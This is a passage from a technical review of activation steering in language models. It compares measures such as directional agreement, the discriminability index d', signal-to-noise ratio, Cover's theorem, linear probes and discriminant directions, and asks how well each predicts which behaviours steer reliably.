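was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. Braun explains this with Jensen's inequality, which states that for a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least the function of the average. Length is convex, because the midpoint of two vectors is never longer than the average of their lengths. The mean length of the differences is therefore at least the length of their mean, so M is never below 1. It equals 1 only if nothing cancels, which requires every difference to point the same way.

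The connection with agreement can be made exact. Projecting the differences onto the steering direction gives

|s| = (1/N) Σ |dᵢ| cos θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between dᵢ and s. Dividing by the mean length shows that 1/M is the average of cos θᵢ with longer differences given more weight. In other words, 1/M is a length-weighted version of directional agreement. A ratio of 2 means a weighted agreement of 0.5, and a ratio of 4 means 0.25. The values of 1/A in the table, 2.1 for the top group and 5.3 for the bottom one, agree well with the ratios Braun measured.

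Agreement, convergence and the length ratio therefore all measure the same property. Checking that they are consistent helps verify the calculations, but together they count as only one piece of evidence about steering.

The length of the steering vector alone is less informative, because it depends on both the agreement among the differences and their typical size. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the mean activation difference and how strongly the steered model expressed the trait. One would expect some relationship in Braun's data, because the differences were similar in length and lower agreement made the steering vector shorter. But the studies used different behaviours and measures of success, and the 50-behaviour comparison did not test the direction of individual differences.

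### Seven ways to build a vector for the same behaviour

If low agreement causes steering to fail, then training prompts that raise agreement should make steering more reliable. The comparison of seven kinds of training prompt partly tests this.

Six of the seven kinds of prompt add an instruction, worked examples or both, which encourage the behaviour in the positive prompt and discourage it in the negative one. These additions already make the two prompts differ, so the answer letter is optional. If the prompt omits the letter, the experimenter records the activation where the model is about to produce the answer letter, rather than after the letter, where the next token is probably a closing bracket.

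Vectors from two different kinds of prompt could be nearly perpendicular, but some kinds gave fairly similar vectors. Braun and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.61 to 0.86 between vectors from the three kinds that combined an answer letter with an instruction, examples or both. The three kinds without a letter gave cosine similarities of only 0.32 to 0.44.

The effects of steering were much more similar than the vectors. Braun reports that for many pairs of prompt types, the correlation of steering performance across datasets was above 0.8. This is possible because, to first order, the effect on a prompt depends on s only through its component along the gradient g(x). For example, the vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.1, but with the gradient (1, 0, 0) both change the logit difference by 1. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two steering vectors can share the small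 part that changes the logit difference and differ in almost everything else.

The table gives the mean change in the logit difference and, after the slash, the percentage of anti-steerable prompts.

| Training prompt | Six most steerable datasets | All 36 datasets | Six least steerable datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter (standard) | 2.74 / 17.5 | 1.30 / 33.2 | 0.29 / 48.3 |
| Instruction | 2.12 / 9.5 | 0.91 / 29.2 | 0.28 / 43.1 |
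| Examples | 2.34 / 11.7 | 0.79 / 34.7 | 0.34 / 49.7 |
| Letter and instruction | 2.71 / 16.8 | 1.05 / 37.4 | −0.29 / 50.1 |
| Letter and examples | 2.59 / 22.5 | 0.63 / 42.9 | −1.06 / 59.9 |
| Instruction and examples | 3.15 / 10.3 | 0.99 / 29.9 | −0.19 / 44.7 |
| Letter, instruction and examples | 2.55 / 22.3 | 0.58 / 42.8 | −1.19 / 55.3 |

In another set of averages over all datasets in the same paper, the anti-steerable fractions differ by up to four percentage points, but the seven kinds rank in nearly the same order.

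### Where agreement stops predicting

According to Braun, adding an instruction or examples to the prompts raised agreement, which made the vectors converge with far fewer pairs. The effect was largest for the two kinds of prompt that had an instruction and no answer letter. For most datasets, a vector built from 10 such pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector. By the convergence formula, that requires an agreement of about 0.7, far above the 0.48 average for the most steerable datasets with standard prompts.

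Yet these highly consistent vectors moved 29% to 30% of prompts the wrong way across all datasets, compared with 33% for standard vectors. In the six most steerable datasets, standard vectors moved only 17.5% the wrong way, even though their activation differences agreed less than those of the highly consistent vectors. The highly consistent vectors also had a smaller mean effect over all datasets than the standard vectors.

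The kinds of prompt that combine an instruction with an answer letter are even harder to reconcile with the idea that higher agreement makes steering work better. Their subset vectors had cosines above 0.8 with the full-data vector in every dataset, even for small subsets. If that holds at 10 pairs, the agreement was at least about 0.38 in every dataset, twice the average for the least steerable datasets with standard prompts. Yet in those datasets, adding an instruction to the standard prompt changed the mean effect from 0.29 to −0.29, and adding both an instruction and examples lowered it to −1.19. Higher agreement may even have made steering worse here, because differences that cancel less give a longer steering vector, which does more harm when it points in an unhelpful direction.

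The likely reason is that repeated text itself makes the activation differences agree. If every positive prompt begins with one instruction and every negative prompt with another, the difference between those instructions adds a similar component to every activation difference. Averaging does not remove that component, which may represent the behaviour but may also represent the wording of the instruction or the fact that the prompt forbids something. The same problem occurred in the example where the positive answer was always B.

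It would also explain why agreement can rank datasets but not ways of building a vector. When every dataset uses the same kind of prompt, the components that come from the prompt's format are similar throughout, so most of the variation in agreement comes from the questions and the behaviour. The format components change with the kind of prompt, so an agreement of 0.7 under one kind is not comparable with 0.4 under another. Averages over datasets don't show whether agreement could be used to pick the best of the seven kinds for a particular behaviour. Testing that would require correlating agreement with steering success across the seven kinds within each dataset.

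All test questions used the standard format, without instructions or examples, and Braun cautions that this may have favoured vectors trained on standard-format prompts. This could explain some of the weaker mean effects. It doesn't readily explain why vectors from instruction-only prompts, which differ more from the standard format, had fewer reversals than vectors from prompts that combined an instruction with a letter.

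Because none of the seven kinds of prompt made steering reliable, Braun concludes that the problem is mainly how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data probably can't fix it. He suggests that each kind of prompt gives a different linear approximation to the same non-linear representation. The evidence for his conclusion is weaker than the evidence that agreement ranks datasets. All seven kinds used the same questions and answer options, so a dataset whose questions test the behaviour badly would do badly with all of them. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that low agreement could arise because the training data fail to bring out a coherent direction. Deciding between the two explanations would take several independently written question sets for the same behaviour.

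## Separation along the steering direction

Directional agreement compares the two activations within each pair. It doesn't depend on where the pair lies in activation space, so it can be high even when the positive activations as a group overlap the negative ones. Braun also measured how far apart the two groups lie along the steering direction and found that steering works better in datasets where they are well separated.

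### Positions on the difference-of-means line

The difference-of-means line passes through the mean negative activation μ⁻ and the mean positive activation μ⁺, so it runs in the direction of the steering vector s. Projecting an activation a onto the line means finding the point on the line closest to a. Braun gives that point the coordinate

κ = 2(a − μ)·s / |s|²,

where μ is the midpoint between the two class means. This scale puts μ⁻ at −1, the midpoint at 0 and μ⁺ at 1 in every dataset.

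In the earlier two-dimensional example, the positive activations are (4, 1) and (2, 5), the negative activations are (1, 0) and (1, 4), and s = (2, 1). The midpoint μ is (2, 2.5). For the activation (1, 0), (a − μ)·s = −2 − 2.5 = −4.5 and |s|² = 5, so κ = 2(−4.5)/5 = −1.8. The other negative activation has κ = −0.2, and both positive ones have κ = 1.

Adding λs to any activation raises its κ by 2λ. With λ = 1, the two negative activations in the example move to κ values of 0.2 and 1.8. Their mean now equals the positive mean, but they are as far apart as before.

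### The discriminability index and its relatives

The discriminability index, d', comes from signal detection theory, where it describes how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. It is the distance between the two class means along the line, divided by the pooled standard deviation:

d' = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √(½(var(κ⁺) + var(κ⁻))).

The means are always 2 apart on the κ scale, so a d' of 4 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5, and a d' of 1 to a standard deviation of 2. Unlike directional agreement, d' does not depend on how the activations are paired. The two pairings in the earlier example had agreements of 0.97 and 0.47 but the same d'.

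Braun checked d' against three other measures of separation:

- The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive activation lies further along the line than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 if the classes are not separated at all.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two classes. Put differently, it is the largest difference that any cutoff on the line can produce between the share of positive activations above it and the share of negative ones.
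- The overlap coefficient is the area that lies under both density curves.

If both classes follow normal distributions with the same variance, d' determines all three:

| d' | Share of each class past the midpoint | AUROC | KS statistic | Overlap coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
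| 6 | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

In Braun's data, d' correlated strongly with each of the other measures. He prefers d' because it keeps growing after the overlap has disappeared, whereas the others reach their limits. This matters because the classes in many of his datasets hardly overlap along the line. But d' uses only means and variances, so it can mislead if a class forms two clusters or has a few extreme outliers.

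### The signal-to-noise ratio

Bhattarai and Alhanai use a different measure of separation, the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |s|² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻).

Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariance matrices of the positive and negative activations, and the trace, Tr, sums the variances in all dimensions. SNR therefore compares the gap between the means with the scatter in every direction, while d' compares it only with the scatter along the line.

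To relate the two, let v be the within-class variance along the line and T the total within-class variance, each averaged over the two classes. Then d'² = |s|²/v and SNR = |s|²/(2T), which gives

SNR = (d'²/2) × (v/T).

The factor v/T is the share of within-class variance that lies along the line. If the activations spread equally in all D dimensions, this share is 1/D and SNR = d'²/(2D). In a 4,096-dimensional space, a d' of 4 would then give an SNR of 0.002.

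The two measures can rank datasets differently because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose two datasets both have a steering vector of length 4. In the first, the within-class variance is 1 along the steering vector and 99 in all other directions combined, so d' is 4 and SNR is 16/200 = 0.08. In the second, the variance is 16 along the vector and 4 in all other directions combined, so d' is 1 and SNR is 16/40 = 0.4. The first dataset therefore has the higher d' but the lower SNR. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that SNR predicted steerability well, but they did not compare it with d'.

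SNR is also related to directional agreement. If the two activations in a pair had nothing in common, the mean squared length of the activation differences would be |s|² + Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻. For differences of similar length, A is |s| divided by that length, so

A² ≈ SNR/(1 + SNR).

An SNR of 0.08 would then mean an agreement of 0.27. In real contrast pairs, however, both activations come from the same question. Whatever the question contributes to both cancels in their difference but still counts as variance in SNR. Agreement is therefore usually higher than this formula suggests. Adding questions on more varied topics could lower SNR but would not lower agreement.

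### Where separation and agreement part ways

Two constructed datasets show how far d' and agreement can diverge. Both have a steering vector of length 2.

In the first case, the questions differ in how strongly they bring out the behaviour. The negative activations have a standard deviation of 4 along the line, and each positive activation is exactly its negative partner plus s. Every activation difference equals s, so agreement is perfect. But d' is only 0.5, and 40% of each class lies on the other class's side of the midpoint.

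In the second, the activations scatter along the line with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each difference also has a component of length 10 at right angles to the line, in an unrelated direction for each pair. With enough pairs, these components cancel in the mean. Agreement is about 2/√(4 + 100), or 0.20, about as low as in Braun's least steerable group. Yet d' is 4, so only 2% of each class lies past the midpoint.

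| Constructed dataset | Agreement | d' | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter along the line | 1.00 | 0.5 | at most 0.13 |
| Scatter at right angles to the line | 0.20 | 4 | about 0.04 |

The SNR in the last row assumes that the scatter at right angles is independent in the two classes.

Steering should still work when activations are spread out along the steering direction. To first order, it changes the logit difference by λ g(x)·s. If the logit difference rises at a constant rate along that direction, this change is the same wherever the activation starts, so steering raises the logit difference equally on every prompt and no prompt is anti-steerable. The spread still lowers d', so predictions based on d' would be wrong to expect failure here.

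The low d' would better predict how many answers change. Suppose the model gives the positive answer whenever κ is above 0. With λ = 1, the shift moves an activation across the midpoint only if it started between −2 and 0. That range contains 20% of the negative activations when d' is 0.5, and 95% when d' is 4. For normal classes with equal variance, this share equals the KS statistic.

When the scatter is at right angles to the steering direction, whether steering works depends on the source of the scatter. It might come from the answer letters or the wording of the options, which are unrelated to the behaviour. These contributions cancel in the steering vector, so steering could work well, and someone who relied on agreement would wrongly reject the dataset. Alternatively, the model might represent the behaviour in a different direction for each question. The gradients g(x) would then probably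 differ between prompts too, and the steering vector would capture only the small part that the questions share. In that case, the low agreement is a justified warning and the high d' is misleading. The activations alone do not show which explanation is right.

### Braun's results for d'

Braun calculated d' for his 36 datasets and compared it with the measures of steering success he had used for agreement. Datasets with a higher d' had a better steerability rank, a larger mean change in the logit difference and a smaller fraction of anti-steerable prompts. All three rank correlations were statistically significant.

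Separation is also correlated with agreement. Braun and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.71 across the 36 datasets, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.84. With so few datasets and such closely related predictors, it is hard to tell whether d' improves the prediction once agreement is known.

In Braun and colleagues' most steerable dataset, corrigible-neutral-HHH, the projected activations form two narrow peaks around −1 and 1, with a clear gap between them. In subscribes-to-average-utilitarianism, one of the least steerable, the means are also at −1 and 1, but the activations extend from about −6 to 6 and the two distributions mostly overlap. For 500 roughly normal values per class, a range that wide implies a d' near 1, compared with about 8 for corrigible-neutral-HHH.

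Between these extremes, d' falls gradually. The positive and negative activations are well separated along the line in the nine most steerable datasets and slightly less so in the next nine. They overlap substantially only in the less steerable half, and most in the bottom nine datasets.

One of those nine, myopic-reward, seems to be an exception. Judging by the scale of its plot, its activations cluster about as tightly around their means as those of the most steerable datasets, yet the behaviour steers badly. It was also one of the datasets in which Tan and colleagues found two separate clusters of per-prompt slopes, so the vector's effect differed between kinds of prompt even though the activations look well separated.

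The correlation between d' and the mean change in the logit difference is partly automatic, as with agreement, because a longer steering vector raises both d' and the effect at λ = 1.

Bas and Novak found a null result for the size of the mean activation difference, which had a rank correlation of −0.12 with trait expression. This does not necessarily contradict Braun, because they did not divide that size by the spread of the activations and so did not test d'. Their paper also describes the measured quantity both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores, which makes the result hard to interpret.

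### Inflation from measuring on the training activations

Like agreement, d' comes out too high when the same activations serve to build the steering vector and to measure the separation. Suppose the two classes do not differ at all, and the activations spread equally in D dimensions with standard deviation σ. With n activations per class, the two sample means still differ by chance. Their squared distance is about 2Dσ²/n, because every dimension contributes a little. The difference-of-means line runs along exactly this chance difference, so the apparent separation is

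d' ≈ √(2D/n).

For D = 4,096 and n = 250, this gives 5.7 for two identical classes.

The bias in real data should be far smaller. Most of the variance in real activations lies in relatively few directions, so the formula should use roughly the number of those directions in place of D. With 50 directions, the chance value would be 0.6. The two activations in a contrast pair also share a question, which further reduces the chance difference between the means. Braun's least separated datasets had a d' near 1, so their bias can't have been much more than 1. The bias could still distort comparisons between studies with different numbers of pairs. Measuring d' on held-out activations would avoid the problem.

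SNR has a similar bias, but its chance value is about 1/n regardless of the number of dimensions, where n is the number of activations per class. For n = 250, the chance value is about 0.004.

Chance differences could also explain why, as Bas and Novak added examples, the gap between the mean positive and mean negative activations shrank while steering improved. If sampling noise inflates the gap in small samples, adding examples would shrink the gap and make the estimate of the steering vector more accurate. Bas and Novak instead took the result as further evidence that separation is a poor guide to how well steering will work.

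### From overlap to failure

Braun offers an explanation for the correlation between d' and steering success. Laid out step by step, it goes roughly as follows:

1. In poorly steerable datasets, the positive and negative activations overlap along the difference-of-means line.
2. Steering moves every activation the same distance along that line.
3. Where the classes overlap, the move carries fewer activations from the negative side to the positive side.
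4. The model shows the target behaviour when its activation lies on the positive side.
5. Steering therefore changes the behaviour less often in datasets with a lot of overlap.

The overlap is measured, and the equal shift follows from the definition of steering. The claim about crossing the midpoint follows from the arithmetic of normal distributions, as in the comparison of 20% with 95% above. The weak premise is that an activation's position on the line determines what the model does.

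A projection shows where activations lie, but the later layers determine what effect that has. Moving along the line changes the answer only if g(x)·s is large enough, and d' contains no information about g(x). Even a direction that separates the classes perfectly could therefore have no effect on the output. Braun notes that his coordinate κ has a meaningful interpretation only if the steering direction closely matches the model's representation of the behaviour and that representation is linear. These conditions may not hold in a dataset that steers badly.

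Braun also records activations at the answer letter, which the experimenter supplies, but tests steering one token earlier, before the model has produced a letter. Good separation therefore shows that the activations encode which answer was supplied, but not that the same direction helps determine which answer the model gives.

A high d', like high agreement, could reflect any property that differs consistently between the answers, such as the smaller sum in myopic-reward, so it does not show which property the model represents.

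Even if position did govern behaviour, overlap would not explain anti-steerable prompts. Steering with a positive λ always moves an activation towards the positive end, so if the logit difference rises along the line, steering must raise it on every prompt, however much the classes overlap. Overlap could reduce the number of answers that change, but Braun's measures of success use shifts in the logit difference, not counts of changed answers. If the logit difference levelled off far from the midpoint, widely scattered prompts would respond more weakly, but they still wouldn't reverse. A reversal requires the logit difference to fall along part of the line or to respond differently on different prompts.

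In the six most steerable datasets, standard steering vectors moved 17.5% of prompts in the wrong direction, even though the positive and negative activations in these datasets hardly overlap. Something other than overlap must cause these failures, and it may also cause many of the failures in the other datasets.

### Testing whether position matters

If position on the line governs behaviour, a prompt's starting position should help predict how it responds to steering. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues proposed in *Predictable Steering* that this position be used to predict success on individual prompts, and that d' be used to choose the steering layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) tests both ideas on multiple-choice questions and open-ended text.

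On multiple-choice questions, whether steering succeeded was related to the sign of κ, which shows which side of the midpoint a prompt starts on. This relationship did not hold in datasets with a low d'. Both findings fit Braun's account, in which a prompt's position is informative only when the classes are well separated.

In open-ended generation, the sign of κ did not predict steering success, either for vectors built from the model's responses or for vectors built from prompts alone. *Sweep Less, Steer More* concludes that the clear relationship on multiple-choice questions may be a product of that simple format. This is a serious problem for the premise, which was supposed to describe how the model represents a behaviour. That representation should not depend on whether the answer is a letter or a paragraph.

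*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test of function vectors, which researchers derive from worked examples of a task. The researchers kept the task the same but changed which output label stood for which answer. Without steering, the models followed the new labels. If steering had put the model into the internal state for a particular answer, its effect on the labels should have reversed. The effect did not reverse, which suggests that the vector was pushing the model towards particular outputs.

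The same study compared each function vector with other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the function vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, while four comparison vectors ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In a Qwen model, the function vector had an effect of 0.54, but three comparison vectors had effects of 0.61 to 0.67, and a random vector had an effect of 0.18. A large vector can therefore produce the intended output even when its direction has no special connection with the task. The vectors in these experiments were much larger than natural changes in the models' activations, so the results may not apply to CAA with a multiplier of 1.

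Choosing a layer by d' worked better than judging individual prompts by κ. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layers with the highest d' gave most of the improvement possible at the best layer. The method also worked in open-ended generation, although the results depended somewhat on which token supplied the training activations. So d' can help predict at which layers steering will work, even when a prompt's position on the line is a poor predictor of how steering will affect it.

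## Linear separability in the full activation space

The discriminability index measures separation only along the steering direction. Two classes that overlap along that direction may still lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary at another angle. With the usual number of contrast pairs, practically every dataset has such a boundary, even if its labels are random, so checking for one does little to predict where steering will fail.

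### Cover's theorem

Two sets of activations are linearly separable if some vector w and number b make w·a + b positive for every positive activation a and negative for every negative one. The points where w·a + b = 0 form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and an ordinary plane in three.

Three points in a plane that do not lie on one line can be labelled positive or negative in eight ways, and in each case a straight line separates the labels. With four points at the corners of a square, 14 of the 16 labellings are separable. The exceptions are the two in which one pair of diagonally opposite corners is positive and the other pair is negative.

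In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the separable labellings of N points in D dimensions. If the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the number is

C(N, D) = 2 Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, D.

For the square this gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14. When N is at most D + 1, it gives 2ᴺ, which is every possible labelling. This is because requiring w·a + b to equal 1 for each positive activation and −1 for each negative one gives N equations in D + 1 unknowns. General position makes these equations independent, so they have a solution whatever the labels.

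In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B Chat, any labelling of up to 4,097 activations is therefore separable. Braun tested separability on 500 positive and 500 negative activations per dataset, so a hyperplane would have separated them even if he had assigned the labels at random. Because all 36 datasets are bound to be separable, separability can't explain why some of them steer better than others.

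More data would eventually remove the guarantee. The share of separable labellings equals the probability that N − 1 fair coin tosses give at most D heads, so it is one half at N = 2(D + 1), or 8,194 activations for this model. The normal approximation in the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives a share of 98.5% for 8,000 activations and 1.2% for 8,400. Braun's datasets have 1,000 questions each, so using every contrast pair in a dataset would still keep the number of activations well below the limit.

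This conclusion holds even though real activations have most of their variance in relatively few directions, because general position only requires them to vary a little in the others. But the separating hyperplane may then depend on tiny differences between individual activations, which would make it useless for new ones.

### Telling real separation from chance

The simplest remedy is to test the hyperplane on activations that were not used to fit it. If each label were set by a coin toss, the hyperplane would classify about half of these new activations correctly. Both members of a contrast pair should go in the same set, whether the fitting set or the test set, because they share a question that a classifier could memorise.

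A good held-out score doesn't show that the classifier has found the intended concept. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five linear probes (linear classifiers on activations) to detect deception in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Three had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples in the training format, but the best of the five reached 0.706 on dialogues in which the model played a character with a reason to lie.

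Another option is to measure the margin, the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest activation. A wide margin means small changes to the activations would not move them to the wrong side. But chance can produce a margin too. For N = 1,000 points spread equally across D = 4,096 dimensions, random labels allow a margin of at least √((D − N)/N), or about 1.8 standard deviations. The measured margin therefore needs to be compared with the margin after shuffling the labels.

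Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this kind of comparison into a general method. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

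| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good by accuracy, but the neural network can memorise more. Ranking layers by selectivity can also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

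*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to the control task. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the task rewards memorisation and hardly resembles language. With contrast pairs, a more natural control is to swap the positive and negative labels in a random half of the pairs, refit the classifier and measure the separation again. If the separation barely falls, the original result was mostly due to the number of dimensions.

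### Two slanted clusters

Even when a separating boundary is real, the mean difference may not reveal it. Suppose all positive activations lie on the line y = x + 1 and all negative ones on y = x − 1, and x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 in both classes. The line y = x separates the two classes perfectly.

The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the steering vector is (0, 2). Along this vector, the means are 2 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 5, so d' is only 2/5 = 0.4, and 42% of each class lies on the other class's side of the midpoint.

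The clusters overlap in y because both stretch along the diagonal, so a point's y value depends mostly on x. Subtracting x removes this shared variation, leaving y − x equal to 1 for every positive activation and −1 for every negative one. The direction (−1, 1) therefore separates the classes, even though they overlap along (0, 1).

Linear discriminant analysis finds such directions automatically. Its formula is

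w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻),

where Σ_W is the within-class covariance matrix, averaged over the two classes. The inverse shrinks the parts of the mean difference that lie in directions where each class varies a lot. No other direction has a higher d'.

To apply the formula to the slanted clusters, we need some variation across the lines, since otherwise Σ_W has no inverse. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to y, Σ_W has rows (25, 25) and (25, 25.04), and w is proportional to (−1, 1). Along w, d' is 2/0.2 = 10, while along the mean difference it is still 0.4.

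The general relationship is easiest to see along the principal axes of Σ_W, the perpendicular directions in which the within-class variation is uncorrelated. Let sₖ be the component of the steering vector along axis k and vₖ the within-class variance along it. Then

- along the discriminant direction, d'² = Σ sₖ²/vₖ
- along the mean difference, d'² = (Σ sₖ²)² / Σ sₖ²vₖ.

An axis with very little variance can dominate the discriminant sum even if the means are close together on it. Along the mean difference, high variance on one axis can obscure a clear gap on another. The two values are equal only if the variance is the same on every axis where the means differ.

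Logistic regression models the log-odds of the positive label as w·a + b and chooses w and b to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, it gives the discriminant direction when there is enough data. With separable data, making w longer always makes the labels more probable, so the method needs a penalty on the length of w. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that a very weak penalty leads to the direction with the widest margin. A very strong penalty gives every activation nearly the same influence on w, which leads to the mean difference if the classes are equally large.

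### The discriminant in Braun's data

Braun fitted both classifiers to each of his 36 datasets, projected the activations onto the resulting directions and calculated d'. In a highly steerable dataset, the two classes were far apart along the discriminant direction. In a less steerable one, they were closer together and d' was lower, but they were still fully separated, whereas they overlapped along the difference-of-means line. Logistic regression gave similar results, with very little overlap even in the nine least steerable datasets.

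Across datasets, the d' values for the discriminant and the difference-of-means line were not significantly correlated with each other, but the logistic regression values were significantly correlated with both. Braun concludes that separation predicts reliable steering regardless of the projection used to measure it.

That conclusion is too strong for the discriminant. The correlations compare the three kinds of d' with one another, not with steering success. Braun's two examples also show a clearer pattern than his description of the individual datasets. Over much of the steerability ranking, d' on the discriminant barely changes, and he describes the positive and negative activations as overlapping along the discriminant in the nine least steerable datasets. Such overlap would mean that the fitted direction was a poor separator, since Cover's theorem all but guarantees that a better one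 existed.

Braun also scored the classifiers on the same activations he fitted them to. With 1,000 activations, Σ_W has rank at most 998, so in 4,096 dimensions it has no inverse. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) describes the resulting complete data piling, in which all the training points of each class project onto a single point along certain directions. The within-class variance along these directions is zero, so d' is infinite. According to *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022), the direction that puts the two piles furthest apart depends so heavily on the training data that it classifies new data poorly.

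A finite d' on the discriminant must therefore come from a workaround, such as ignoring the directions without variance or adding a constant to the diagonal of Σ_W, and its size depends partly on the workaround. This could be one reason it doesn't correlate with d' along the difference-of-means line, where overfitting is much milder.

Braun also notes that adding the steering vector moves the negative activations onto the positive ones along the discriminant. This isn't evidence that the model's behaviour will change, because the class means then coincide along every direction. In the slanted example, the steering vector moves every point (x, x − 1) to (x, x + 1), exactly onto the positive line, even though d' is 0.4.

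### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity measures how separable two classes are, not just whether they are separable. Bhattarai and Alhanai apply it to the convex hulls of the two classes. The convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages; in a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Two finite sets are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not meet.

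The method projects both hulls onto a randomly chosen subspace and checks whether they are still separable. Let N_crit be the smallest number of dimensions at which this succeeds with high probability. Manifold capacity is

α = 2/N_crit.

Compact classes that lie far apart remain separable in a few random dimensions, so their capacity is high. If 20 dimensions are enough, α is 0.1, and if 200 are needed, α is 0.01. Long, thin classes lower the capacity, as in the slanted clusters. If x runs from −10 to 10, the two classes are perfectly separable in the plane, but projecting them onto a randomly chosen line keeps them apart only about 3% of the time.

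Unlike plain separability, this measure can distinguish real labels from random ones. By Cover's theorem, 1,000 randomly labelled points are linearly separable with a probability of about one half in 499 dimensions, and almost certainly separable in slightly more dimensions. Their capacity is therefore about 0.004, however many dimensions the original space has. Random labels give a higher capacity in smaller samples, about 0.04 for 100 points, so datasets should be compared at equal size. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that capacity correlates with steerability, though generally less strongly than the signal-to-noise ratio does.

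### Whether a better classifier steers better

A discriminant that separates the classes better than the mean difference is not necessarily a better direction to steer along, as the slanted clusters show. Suppose the two lines differ in the target behaviour and x measures something unrelated, such as the formality of the text. Raising x by 1 moves an activation by (1, 1), and changing the behaviour moves it by (0, 2). The discriminant shift (−1, 1) equals (0, 2) − (1, 1), so it changes the behaviour but also makes the text less formal. Subtracting x helps us read the behaviour from an existing activation, but it causes this side effect when we add the discriminant shift to the activation.

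Statisticians distinguish between a filter, which extracts a signal from data, and a pattern, which describes how the data change with the signal. Sadeghi and Becker show that multiplying the discriminant direction by the covariance matrix of all the activations gives a multiple of the mean difference. The discriminant direction is therefore a filter, and the mean difference is its corresponding pattern.

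They tested whether this matters in practice, using a family of directions between the two:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻),

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number, unrelated to the steering multiplier. A small λ gives a direction close to the discriminant, and a very large one gives the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the slanted example τ is about 25, and the direction at λ = τ lies 18 degrees from the discriminant and 27 degrees from the mean difference.

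The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The researchers tested each direction at the strength that changed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same small amount, so that no direction could score higher merely by disturbing the model more. Directions near λ = τ classified held-out texts best, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The table gives their steering effect relative to that of the mean difference, which is set to 1.

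| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for classifying was. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations when the test was repeated at ten layers per model. For truthfulness, the best classifiers were poor steering vectors, and no direction clearly steered better than the mean difference. For sentiment, directions in between steered better than those at either end, but this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma when the texts used for classifying matched those used for steering.

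Geometry explains most of the weakness of the best classifiers. Their cosine similarity with the mean difference was 0.25 to 0.46, and they could be applied only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly as the mean difference within the limit on side effects. If only the component along the mean difference changes behaviour, their effect relative to that of the mean difference is the cosine similarity multiplied by the ratio of strengths. For truthfulness in Llama, this predicts 0.38, compared with the measured 0.21. The same calculation reproduced the shape of all six curves, although it consistently underestimated the effects in Gemma.

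Directions that classify well can also steer well. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards admitting that they did not know an answer, the best classifier steered about as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma and somewhat worse in Llama. In Gemma, removing an instruction from the truthfulness prompts weakened the mean difference so much that the direction at λ = τ steered 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference did.

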